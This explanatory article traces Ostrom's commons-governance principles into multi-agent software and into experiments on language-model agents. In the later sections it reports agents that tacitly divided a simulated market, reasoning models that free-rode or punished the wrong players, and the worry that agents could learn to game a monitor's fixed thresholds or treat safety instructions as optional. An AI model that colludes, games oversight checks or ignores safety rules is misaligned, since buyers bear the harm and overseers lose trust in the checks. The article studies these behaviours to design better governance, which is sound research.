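Someone who does well under the old rules has a high *B*ₒ, so the loss of that advantage is already part of *D*. The user then subtracts three costs: the time and effort of agreeing on new rules (*C*₁), the short-term cost of adapting to them (*C*₂), and the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining the system (*C*₃). The change is worthwhile for that user if

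*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃

A change becomes possible when this holds for every member of some group large enough to pass it under the decision rule in force.

Suppose five farmers share a canal and consider two proposals. The table gives each farmer's gain or loss after all three costs.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −11 | 7 |
| Second proposal | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −8 | −6 |

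Unanimity lets farmer E block the first proposal, which benefits the group as a whole, while a simple majority lets A, B and C pass the second, which harms the group as a whole. A rule requiring four votes out of five would pass the first and block the second, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If D also lost slightly from the first proposal, that rule would block it too.

Real users don't have such a table, so they have to guess, and Ostrom expected them to do so in predictable ways. People give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, to recent events than to distant ones, and to the immediate burden of negotiating than to benefits spread over many years. She therefore expected communities to change their rules after a run of bad years, and remarked that people campaigning for new water institutions pray for dry weather before the vote.

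### Three reasons to give people a say

Users often know things that officials don't. The fishers of one Nova Scotia harbour had divided their waters among different kinds of gear, according to the currents and the season. Canada's federal government then froze the number of herring-net licences without warning. Many fishers used these nets only to catch bait and had never obtained a licence. After protests along the coast, officials allowed them to get one.

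People may also be more willing to follow a rule they helped make, even if they added no useful information and an expert would have chosen the same rule.

Or they may be entitled to a say because the rule restricts what they can do or affects how they live. This is a moral claim, and evidence about fish stocks or compliance can't settle it.

Local knowledge, compliance and entitlement are different reasons to give people a say in the rules, and they support different arrangements. A government that only wanted local knowledge could interview the fishers and then decide alone. One that only wanted compliance could limit the vote to people whose cooperation it needed. Entitlement also covers people who have nothing to teach the government and would obey anyway, and it may cover people who never use the resource but are harmed when others misuse it. Whether any of these reasons applies to an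 AI agent is a separate question.

The first two reasons are hard to separate in field studies. Ostrom cites Wai Fung Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-governed systems were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more crops than government-run ones, even after Lam controlled for size and terrain. The farmers may have written better rules, followed them more faithfully, or both. The same problem affects Cox and colleagues' finding that communities with collective choice succeeded more often.

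### Do people follow rules they chose?

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same rule and let only one of them choose it. The results are still hard to interpret, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it, and those people might have cooperated anyway.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10.

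After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's 60 points to 48, so cooperating became the better reply to a partner who cooperated. Cooperating was still risky, because a player would do better by it only if the partner was more than about 94 percent likely to cooperate too.

The computer then randomly selected whether to count a group's votes. If it didn't count them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The students knew whether their votes had counted, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but only some of whom were in groups that had chosen it.

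| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |
| Those who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Those who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated 24 percentage points more when their group chose it than when the computer imposed it, and this difference lasted through the remaining rounds. Among opponents, choosing the fine made no difference at first. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the fine raised cooperation by 50 points when a group chose it, and would have raised it by 36 among the same mix of voters if the computer had imposed it. They concluded that the extra 14 points did not come from what people learned about one another from the result of the vote.

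This is good evidence that choosing a rule can itself improve compliance, at least among students in groups of four. It is weaker evidence that a vote wins over the losing side. The effect may not extend to every kind of rule. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result with a different method of analysis but found no such effect in an experiment where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting helps mainly when people need to coordinate, as they do in a commons.

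People also don't reliably vote for rules that would help them. About 47 percent of the students voted against the fine. In a review of similar experiments, Dal Bó reports that support for efficient institutions may depend on how well people understand their situation. This is consistent with the importance of shared measurements in California.

With experience, people may come to accept sanctions they initially dislike. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose repeatedly between two groups that each paid into a common fund. Members could punish or reward one another in only one of the groups. Only about a third of participants chose that group at first, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing heavily. The experiment doesn't show that choosing the sanctions made them work better,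 because nobody had to live under the same sanctions without a choice.

### Elites, outsiders and large groups

Critics of community management object that a local elite may write the rules for its own benefit. Ostrom accepted that a winning coalition could impose losses on everyone else. She replied that doing so takes a lot of resources if the winners have to enforce the rules themselves, because people who lose from a rule are harder to police. The winners then have a reason to leave the others some of the benefit, but that reason largely disappears if an outside authority enforces the rules.

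California's success is only partly reassuring here, because approval of the West Basin agreement depended on shares of water rights rather than the number of people in favor. Nineteen producers pumped about 85 percent of the water, so a few large companies and cities could come close to passing it alone. The small producers' main protection was that everyone cut by the same percentage. In the Raymond Basin, most of the smaller owners later sold their rights to water companies. Giving the decision to the state doesn't necessarily help the weak either, as the fishers of Mawelle found.

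The procedure for choosing representatives can help. On the Gal Oya irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, organisers from a national research institute and Cornell University brought farmers together in groups of about a dozen. The groups chose representatives by consensus and kept party politics out. Many powerful farmers opposed the groups at first, but their opposition had disappeared by 1983. Farmers near the head of the canals, who were mostly Sinhalese, often let water through to the mostly Tamil farmers at the far end. However, outsiders had started the groups, and Ostrom still considered the arrangement fragile because the farmers' rights had no firm guarantee.

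Her principles offer less to people whom a community shuts out altogether. Törbel's clear boundaries protected the pasture by excluding newcomers, and the third principle gives a say only to those affected by the rules on use. The statistical support for the principles doesn't weaken this objection, because a village could count as a success in the review by Cox and colleagues while denying many of its residents a vote.

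Another objection is that this works only in small groups of similar people. Ostrom had a strong reply on size. Some of the Spanish irrigation systems had more than 13,000 members, who organised first along small canals and then joined these groups into larger ones. The Mawelle fishery failed with only a few hundred fishers who had similar interests. Ostrom also put a small and stable group last in her list of six conditions that make users more likely to adopt better rules.

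Ostrom conceded more about the second condition on the same list, that a change should affect most users in similar ways. In the Turkish port of Bodrum, about 400 fishers belonged to six groups with conflicting interests, including trawler and charter boat crews, and never agreed on any rules. The Raymond Basin's producers also had conflicting interests, but they all pumped the same water and could measure it in acre-feet, so an equal percentage cut was easy to define.

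## How were Ostrom's principles written into software?

Computer scientists began turning Ostrom's principles into programs about a decade before agents built on language models became common. Their much simpler agents requested a resource, such as battery power in a sensor network or electricity on a local grid, and sometimes took more than their share. An engineer couldn't decide who got what quickly or often enough, so the researchers looked for rules that the agents could apply and adjust themselves.

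They were mostly interested in open systems, where parties with competing interests build the agents and nobody can inspect an agent's inner workings. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) points out that agents in such a system may break its rules by accident or on purpose, so designers have to specify what agents are allowed and required to do, as well as what they are able to do. The five freight companies that share the schedule service are in this position because none of them can inspect the others' agents.

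### Roles and powers

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) is the fullest translation of Ostrom's principles into software. It covers the first six of the eight principles. It leaves nesting for later work and satisfies the principle of outside recognition by having no outside authority that could interfere.

The translation depends on distinguishing between the ability, the permission and the institutional power to do something. Anyone can pronounce two people married, but the words only marry them if a registrar says them. Similarly, any agent can send the message "agent 7 is expelled", but it only expels agent 7 if the sender holds the right role.

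Pitt and colleagues use four roles. Members may request resources and vote. A monitor, who must also be a member, reports what others take. A gatekeeper admits and expels members, and a head runs ballots, allocates resources and imposes sanctions. An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Under one setting, the gatekeeper has the power to expel any member, but has permission only once that member's sanctions have reached a set level. If the gatekeeper expels an innocent member, the expulsion takes effect, but the gatekeeper has broken a rule.

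The researchers wrote these rules in the event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true. An event, such as an appointment, makes a fact true, and the fact stays true until another event makes it false. Given a list of events and their times, a program can work out who held which roles and powers at any moment.

### One sanction rule and one rule change

When a monitor reports a member for taking more than the ration in force, the member's offence count goes up by one. The head then has the power to set the member's sanction level equal to that count. A member can make valid requests only while its sanction level is zero.

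Suppose the freight companies adopt these rules unchanged, with a ration of 50 requests a minute, and an agent with a clean record sends 90. The monitor reports the breach, and the agent's breach count goes from 0 to 1. The head then sets the agent's sanction level to 1, and the service no longer has to answer its requests. Later the head resets the level to 0. The agent can make requests again, but its count stays at 1, so another breach raises its sanction level to 2. In the paper's example, the gatekeeper may then expel it.

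This is harsher than the companies' own system, which starts with a notice. A designer could match that system by letting agents at level 1 keep making requests and withdrawing that power at level 2. The count also never expires, so a penalty for the third breach within a week would need an extra rule. The penalty rises with repetition, as in the later wording of Ostrom's fifth principle, but not with the seriousness of each offence, so an agent that sends 51 requests gets the same mark as one that sends 5,000.

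The software version keeps some room for judgement, because the head has the power to impose a sanction but is not required to use it. A member can appeal, and if the head accepts the appeal, the sanction level and the offence count each go down by one.

To change a rule, the head opens a ballot, each member votes once, and the head closes the ballot and declares the result. The declaration changes the rule. If four of the five companies vote for a night limit of 100, the limit becomes 100 when the head declares the result. Nobody has to edit the sanction rule, because it refers to whatever ration is in force.

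The head is obliged to declare the result that the votes and the counting method produce. Agents can fail to meet obligations, so a designer also has to decide whether a false declaration takes effect. Under these rules the members vote, so if the companies wanted one vote per company, they would have to register themselves as members rather than their agents.

### Changing the rules while the system runs

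The ballot is an example of a more general scheme by Alexander Artikis, one of the paper's authors. Agents normally act under an object-level protocol, a set of rules about who may do what and when. While it is running, they can start a meta-protocol to change it, and a meta-meta-protocol to change the meta-protocol. A separate transition protocol sets out when an agent may start a change, who takes which role in it, and which parts of the lower protocol can change.

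Pitt and colleagues matched these levels to Ostrom's operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules. In the schedule service, sending requests is at the object level, voting on the limit is at the meta level, and voting on whether four out of five should be enough is one level higher. Designers can protect something by leaving it off the list of alterable parts. If they listed the night limit but not the right to appeal, no ballot could abolish appeals. The 2012 paper contains no constitutional rules, and the head and some of the voting methods in it are fixed.

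Keeping one level fixed while another changes also avoids a logical problem. In their lecture slides *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) give a short program in which a conclusion is true if either of two conditions holds, but testing one condition deletes a fact that the other needs. The program therefore returns "true" or "false" depending on which condition it tests first. They cite the philosopher Peter Suber's thesis that any system of rules that can rewrite itself without restriction will end in contradictions or questions with no definite answer.

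### What happened in the simulations

Each simulated institution started with 100 members and 20 outsiders, who shared a pool of up to 10,000 units. Together, the members wanted about 4,500 units per step. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps, and in bad periods the pool gained 3,500 units or fewer. An institution failed if its pool was empty or it had no members left.

Half of the outsiders stole from the pool in every run. In the harder runs, half of the members could also take up to 20 percent more than their allocation, and 5 percent of members took more or less than they intended. Under graduated sanctions, a reported member lost access for 5 steps, then 10, then 15, and after that the institution expelled it.

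Pitt and colleagues ran 100 trials of each combination, adding principles in Ostrom's order. The last column of the table shows how much the agents obtained altogether, in thousands of units. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Members | Principles in use | Result | Units obtained (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Boundaries | All pools ran dry around step 140 | 597 |
| All honest | + fit | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
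| All honest | + collective choice | All survived | 1,993 |
| Half overuse, some errors | Boundaries, fit, collective choice | Four-fifths ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half overuse, some errors | + monitoring | Very few ran dry, but well over 50 members expelled | 1,000 |
| Half overuse, some errors | + graduated sanctions | None ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
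| Half overuse, some errors | + appeals | Very few ran dry, and even more members stayed | 1,581 |

The jump from collective choice doesn't strongly support letting members decide, because the comparison was unfair. Members voted on the allocation method at every step, whereas without collective choice an outside program chose it by the same reasoning only once every 50 steps. The result shows the value of responding quickly when the pool runs low, and an outside program that reconsidered at every step might have done just as well.

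Voting also used no resources in these simulations. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues argue in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024) that the burden of communicating and deliberating can become a serious problem with more agents and more frequent decisions. They propose that agents agree in advance on rules that eliminate most of the options, so they have less to deliberate about.

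Without graduated sanctions, the institution expelled members for a single reported offence, even an accidental one. The simulation therefore compared rising penalties with immediate expulsion, and it can't show whether they work better than a flat suspension of moderate length. The programmers also let agents become more compliant after a suspension, which expelled agents had no chance to do. Appeals kept more members in the institution, but sometimes let off deliberate offenders, who were then less likely to reform.

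Monitoring could do more harm than good. Each check used 50 units, so checking 10 percent of 100 members used 500 units per step. When all the members were honest, this emptied every pool before step 150, while nearly all the institutions survived when 1 percent were checked. When half the members were overusing the pool, checking 1 percent saved none of the institutions, while checking 10 percent saved 70 percent of them.

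Pitt and colleagues concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. Their results don't support a claim that strong, since three principles were enough for honest members and adding a fourth could be fatal. They also didn't test every combination. The simulations do show that the principles are precise enough to program, and that their settings must suit the population.

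### A supervising program that revises norms

Other researchers had a supervising program change the norms. It monitors what agents do, compares the results with a goal the system's owner has set, and changes norms that don't help meet that goal.

In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) give each norm a condition, something required or forbidden, a deadline after which the norm no longer applies, and a sanction. This is close to Crawford and Ostrom's grammar with a deadline added. They define three kinds of change to a norm. Relaxing it means fewer courses of behaviour violate it, and strengthening it means more do. Any other change is an alteration, such as swapping which of two cars must give way on a narrow road.

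In one example, cars must stay below 15 km/h on a road 10 km long, and the owner wants every car through within 35 minutes. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes. The supervisor could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic, or end it halfway along the road. It could also leave the limit alone and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers break it.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) automated this last kind of change. Its program learns how often the system meets its goal when agents obey a norm and when they violate it. The program also has a figure for the most that each type of agent would pay to violate the norm.

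To see how a revision works, suppose the freight companies charge one credit for exceeding 50 requests a minute in busy periods. They want the service to run without serious delays in at least 90 percent of the cases they log. (The numbers are invented.)

1. **Monitor.** The logs show agents breaking the limit in 40 percent of cases. The service meets its goal in 98 percent of the cases where the agent kept the limit and 48 percent of those where it didn't.
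2. **Compare with the goal.** Overall, the service succeeds in 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 78 percent of cases, which is too low.
3. **Work out the change needed.** If violations occur at a rate *v*, the success rate is 0.98 − 0.50*v*. For that to reach 0.90, *v* must fall to 16 percent.
4. **Choose a sanction.** Of the twenty agents, five would pay at most one credit to break the limit, three would pay up to three credits, and the rest always comply. At a price of two credits, only the last three violators remain, which is 15 percent. The program raises the charge to two.
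5. **Check again.** The predicted success rate is 90.5 percent. The prediction assumes that the 98 and 48 percent figures stay the same when behaviour changes, so the program keeps monitoring and revises the charge again if necessary.

If the service did better when agents broke the limit, the same calculation would lead the program to lower the charge.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars on a ring road. The program chose one of four fines for each of four traffic conditions, which gives 256 possible combinations. It found a satisfactory combination in about 5 steps on average, compared with 31 for the best search that did not use what the program had learned.

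In one scenario, with mostly cautious drivers and a very low speed limit, the system met its goal only if some drivers broke the limit. On a quiet road with an obstacle, between 9 and 17 percent of drivers had to break it. A fine can produce that share among simulated drivers who care only about speed and money. Relying on violations would have been a poor arrangement for Ostrom's farmers, who kept the rules because they believed others did. Raising the limit would have been more honest than setting one that some drivers had to break.

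*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), describes a later method that changes the norm itself and doesn't need to know what agents would pay. A person or another program labels records of past behaviour as good or bad for the system's goal. The supervisor generates variations of the norm by making its parts more or less specific, then chooses the one that forbids as much of the bad behaviour, and as little of the good, as possible. It searches only some of the possible variations, because finding out whether a perfect norm exists can take too long to be practical.

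Suppose the companies label 100 sessions on the schedule service. In 70 sessions the agent kept to 50 requests a minute, but 4 of these still caused trouble. In the other 30 it went over the limit; 20 of these took place at night and harmed nobody, while the 10 in the daytime caused trouble. The existing limit classifies 76 sessions correctly. Applying it only between six in the morning and midnight would classify 96 correctly, so the program would relax it. This evidence exists only because some agents broke the limit at night, so relaxing a norm that everyone obeys would be harder to justify.

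These supervisors can tighten and relax norms, but they leave out Ostrom's third principle, that most people affected by the rules can help change them. The owner sets the goal and the program selects the norm without a vote by the agents.

### What the designers assumed

Some of this work's assumptions suit language-model agents well, but others are harder to carry over. Its designers did not expect to see inside the agents or to prevent every violation. The governance graph, a 2026 scheme for language-model agents, follows their practice of writing an institution's rules down outside the agents it governs.

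The 2019 supervisor is based on the assumptions that agents have fixed preferences and that a higher fine never leads to more violations. A language-model agent does not weigh fines against a stored list of prices. Its reaction to a fine may depend on the wording of the notice, and its operator can change its instructions or underlying model overnight. The 2022 method handles this better because it works from behaviour, but its records can also go out of date overnight.

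Pitt and colleagues counted offences separately for each named agent and never readmitted an expelled one. In the schedule service, an operator could start a new instance under a new name with a count of zero. The companies could count offences per operator instead, but then one faulty agent would use up the lenient first penalties for all four of the operator's agents.

Pitt and colleagues also assumed that the monitor was a completely reliable observer, and the supervisors of 2018 and 2019 had perfect monitors too. This assumption remains realistic when the monitor only has to count requests, but it fails when a norm depends on meaning, as with the companies' rule on "urgent" requests.

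Finally, the older agents processed sanctions as their programmers specified. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and Hubner, 2024) continues this approach by proposing agents with a built-in engine for norms and sanctions written in a special programming language. A language-model agent usually receives a warning as part of a longer text, and it may misunderstand the warning or give more weight to its operator's instructions. A suspension is more dependable because the service can stop answering the agent whether or not it understands why.

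## Do escalating penalties change what AI agents do?

In a simulated market, language-model agents colluded much less when a program could impose escalating penalties (warnings, fines and suspensions) than when they had only a written ban on collusion or no rules at all (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, *Institutional AI*, 2026). It is less clear whether the escalation caused the drop, because the agents also got credit for good conduct and a notice every round that told them how to comply.

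### Two firms and two products

The game has two firms, each run by one agent, and two products. In every round each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the two firms together make more of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents have instructions to maximise their firm's long-run profit. They see the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and keep notes for themselves, but they can't send each other messages.

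The experiment repeats a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided such a market between them without being told to. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. A product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity.

With those figures, if each firm does the best it can against the other, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Prices settle near 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800, while buyers pay more and get less. A firm that adds 20 units of its rival's product earns 2,000 in that round, so the arrangement lasts only if both firms expect to lose by breaking it.

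Ostrom studied penalties that protect cooperation among the users of a shared resource, such as a pasture. In this market, the penalties instead punish cooperation, to protect buyers who are not players in the game.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gives six pairings. Every pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime:

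- **Ungoverned.** The agents get no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional.** Every prompt contains a notice that prohibits collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. It mentions possible monitoring but sets no penalty.
- **Institutional.** A program watches the market and applies the ladder.

### From a warning to a suspension

The ladder is a governance graph, a published list of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. The researchers fix it in a machine-readable file before the first round. One program, the Oracle, looks for evidence of collusion. Another, the Controller, changes a firm's status using only the moves in the file and records each change in a log that nobody can edit.

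| Status | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starting position | None | |
| Warning | The Oracle finds evidence of collusion | Public notice, no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | The evidence persists during the warning | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained recovery, or credits |
| Suspended | Coordination continues for a required run of rounds | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

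The Oracle checks for four patterns: firms sharply changing their quantities in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and one firm putting most of its output into one product. The last two are signs of a divided market. The Oracle applies fixed numerical thresholds to public market data and uses no language model, so the penalty ladder doesn't depend on firms reporting each other truthfully.

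Suppose a firm drops one of its products and its rival takes over the sales. The Oracle opens a case and cites the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. The rule is written in an extended version of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, and its "or else" clause moves the firm from active to warning status. The Controller checks that the graph allows the move and that no waiting period blocks it, then changes the firm's status. If the pattern persists, the next case leads to a fine.

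A fined firm that restores a competitive pattern for two rounds in a row earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. It can hold at most three credits, and unused credits expire. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates the market.

Both firms see a notice every round with their own status, their rival's status and advice on recovery. In one run that paired Grok with Gemini, a firm learned in round 5 that it was under review until round 11, had one clean round and needed one more. In a run with GPT-5 Mini, a firm learned that its penalty rate had reached 100 percent and it had paid $3,028.20 so far.

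The first penalty is mild, but the second is steep. Using the earlier study's figures, dividing the market earns a firm about 356 extra per round, while a 35 percent fine on 1,800 costs it 630. A firm that pays this lowest fine in more than 57 percent of rounds would therefore do better to compete. Castellón's officials charged a few pennies and relied on shame, reputation and the prospect of heavier penalties, whereas this design requires only that the agents care about profit.

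### Less collusion, after many fines

The main measure is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). It depends on how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, compared with what independent competition would produce. In the example above, a complete division of the market would count as tier 4.

| Averages over 90 runs per regime | Ungoverned | Written ban | Ladder |
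|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ladder lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Runs with the same models resemble one another, so the 90 runs provide less evidence than 90 independent observations would. Treating each pairing as a single observation, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found about a 3 percent probability of getting such a consistent result by chance, the lowest value six pairings can give.

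The written ban had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, where the ban may have made matters worse.

The existence of escalating penalties didn't by itself stop the agents from colluding. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 runs. The first sanction took effect around round 5. Fines outnumbered warnings, which suggests that a warning alone often failed to end the coordination. Suspensions were rare by design, and the Controller rejected 244 requests for them because the coordination had not yet lasted long enough.

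### Was it the rising penalties?

The main comparison shows that escalating fines, combined with monitoring, notices and credits, worked better than a ban with no enforcement, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of escalation. That would require a flat fine with the same monitoring, notices and credits, which the experiment didn't include. It also had no regime with notices but no fines, or with fines but no credits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe smaller trials that varied the prominence of fines, the timing of credits and how long a fine level persisted, but they report no results from them.

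The notices are a serious rival explanation. The ones sent to firms included the words "diversify across commodities", which is close to an instruction to improve the score that the researchers used to measure success. Agents under the written ban also knew to avoid specialising, but they got no reports on their own conduct, and the ban came with an instruction to maximise profit. An agent has a much more specific task if it reads every round that it is under review and needs one more clean round. Similarly, in the schedule service, the notice "you sent 90 requests and the limit is 50" might correct an agent even without a penalty.

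The measure of collusion can also miss cases in which neither firm specialises or dominates. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. The run would score tier 0, yet total output is still 60 units of each product, the price is still 70, and each firm earns 1,500, more than it would by competing. The Oracle might catch this because the firms' quantities would be suspiciously alike. The fall in total profit suggests that the escalating penalties did more than change the form of collusion, although fines may account for some of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and a more capable pair of agents would be more likely to find this way around them.

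The agents had no part in making or changing the rules. The researchers tried several versions of the penalty ladder, then chose one and fixed it before the reported runs. They leave rules for safely updating such an institution to later work. The experiment therefore applies Ostrom's fifth principle without her third, and it can't show whether agents comply better with a ladder they helped to choose. Most work in this area has the same limitation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with shared resources, the experimenter chose the institution or set its bounds.

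The system is designed to work even if agents are indifferent to its rules. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, argue that training can't guarantee good conduct, because a model may acquire goals its developers didn't intend and treat safety instructions as optional. They add that agents that behave well alone may still drift into collusion together. They prefer to change the agents' incentives. The market experiment supports their worry about collusion and their proposed remedy, at least for firms whose only goal is profit. It offers less guidance on norms that agents gain nothing measurable by breaking, because it is unclear what a fine should outweigh in those cases.

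### When agents punish one another

In the market, a program imposed the penalties, so the firms bore none of the cost of enforcement. Ostrom's farmers and villagers often had to impose penalties themselves. Experimenters study this as costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members couldn't, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Agents in the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens to spend,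 and could use one token to give another agent one token or take three away.

If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each has 40.

| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
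| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |

The last three rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the older kind of model. The agents whose cooperation collapsed often cited game theory or the advantage of free-riding in their explanations.

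People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and the most cooperative ones hardly punished at all. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four of their tokens in total. The model that punished most, o3-mini with high reasoning, averaged 36.95 tokens a round, less than it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. That figure comes from a single run.

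Llama's agents may have cooperated because they could punish. But the rewards may equally explain their cooperation, or they might have cooperated anyway. The agents picked their own group, so the experiment doesn't compare the same agents with and without sanctions.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested groups of four agents over ten rounds, with and without the option to pay one token to remove three from another player. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of freely downloadable models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

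Part of the difference comes from how much people and agents contributed without punishment. People's contributions had fallen to about 3 tokens by the last round, which left a lot of room for them to rise, while the agents' contributions stayed level or rose. The model with 7 billion parameters ended at 15.56 tokens, so punishment could have added at most 4.44. But this doesn't explain why the agents' contributions fell under punishment, and the largest model ended at only 8.01 tokens without it, which left room for a gain as large as people's.

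Some agents also punished the wrong players. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. People sometimes punish generous players in revenge for earlier penalties, but the agents showed almost no sign of retaliation, and at two sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, when there were no earlier penalties to avenge. Teo treats the targeting result as tentative because it changed with model size and with the wording. The punishment amounts are also lower bounds, because the software recorded unreadable answers as zero.

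These two experiments can't test graduated sanctions because the agents had no record of who had offended before, which they would need to start with a small penalty and increase it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so agents couldn't recognise a repeat offender. Teo's agents decided whom to punish from a list of that round's contributions.

Two other studies are more favourable to punishment. Dante, in *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt the commons experiment of Ostrom and colleagues with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. The original had challenged the assumption that people can't make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment is well known and the models' training text probably included descriptions of it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*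 (2025), a preliminary study, the experimenters assigned the agents' starting strategies, some of which included punishment. When the instructions stated no values for the punishment, defectors took over the population by the second round of updating. When the penalties were higher, all the agents moved to cooperative strategies. So the size of a penalty can affect what agents do, but these agents punished because their instructions told them to.

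This evidence does not support applying human results directly to AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in standard games. Only one model reproduced the decline in contributions to a common fund that is usual among people. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time, while every model cooperated either far more often than that or not at all.

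### Do the results hold for newer models?

The contrast between reasoning models and the rest in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' early 2025 experiment probably doesn't hold for newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by letting the others down. In a single round with nothing added to encourage cooperation, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The instructions differed between the two experiments too. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points, while the earlier study gave them no goal.

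They then added arrangements that make cooperation pay. None of these is costly punishment, but some resemble it. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with their partners' histories too | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with their own recent history | 0.32 |
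| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

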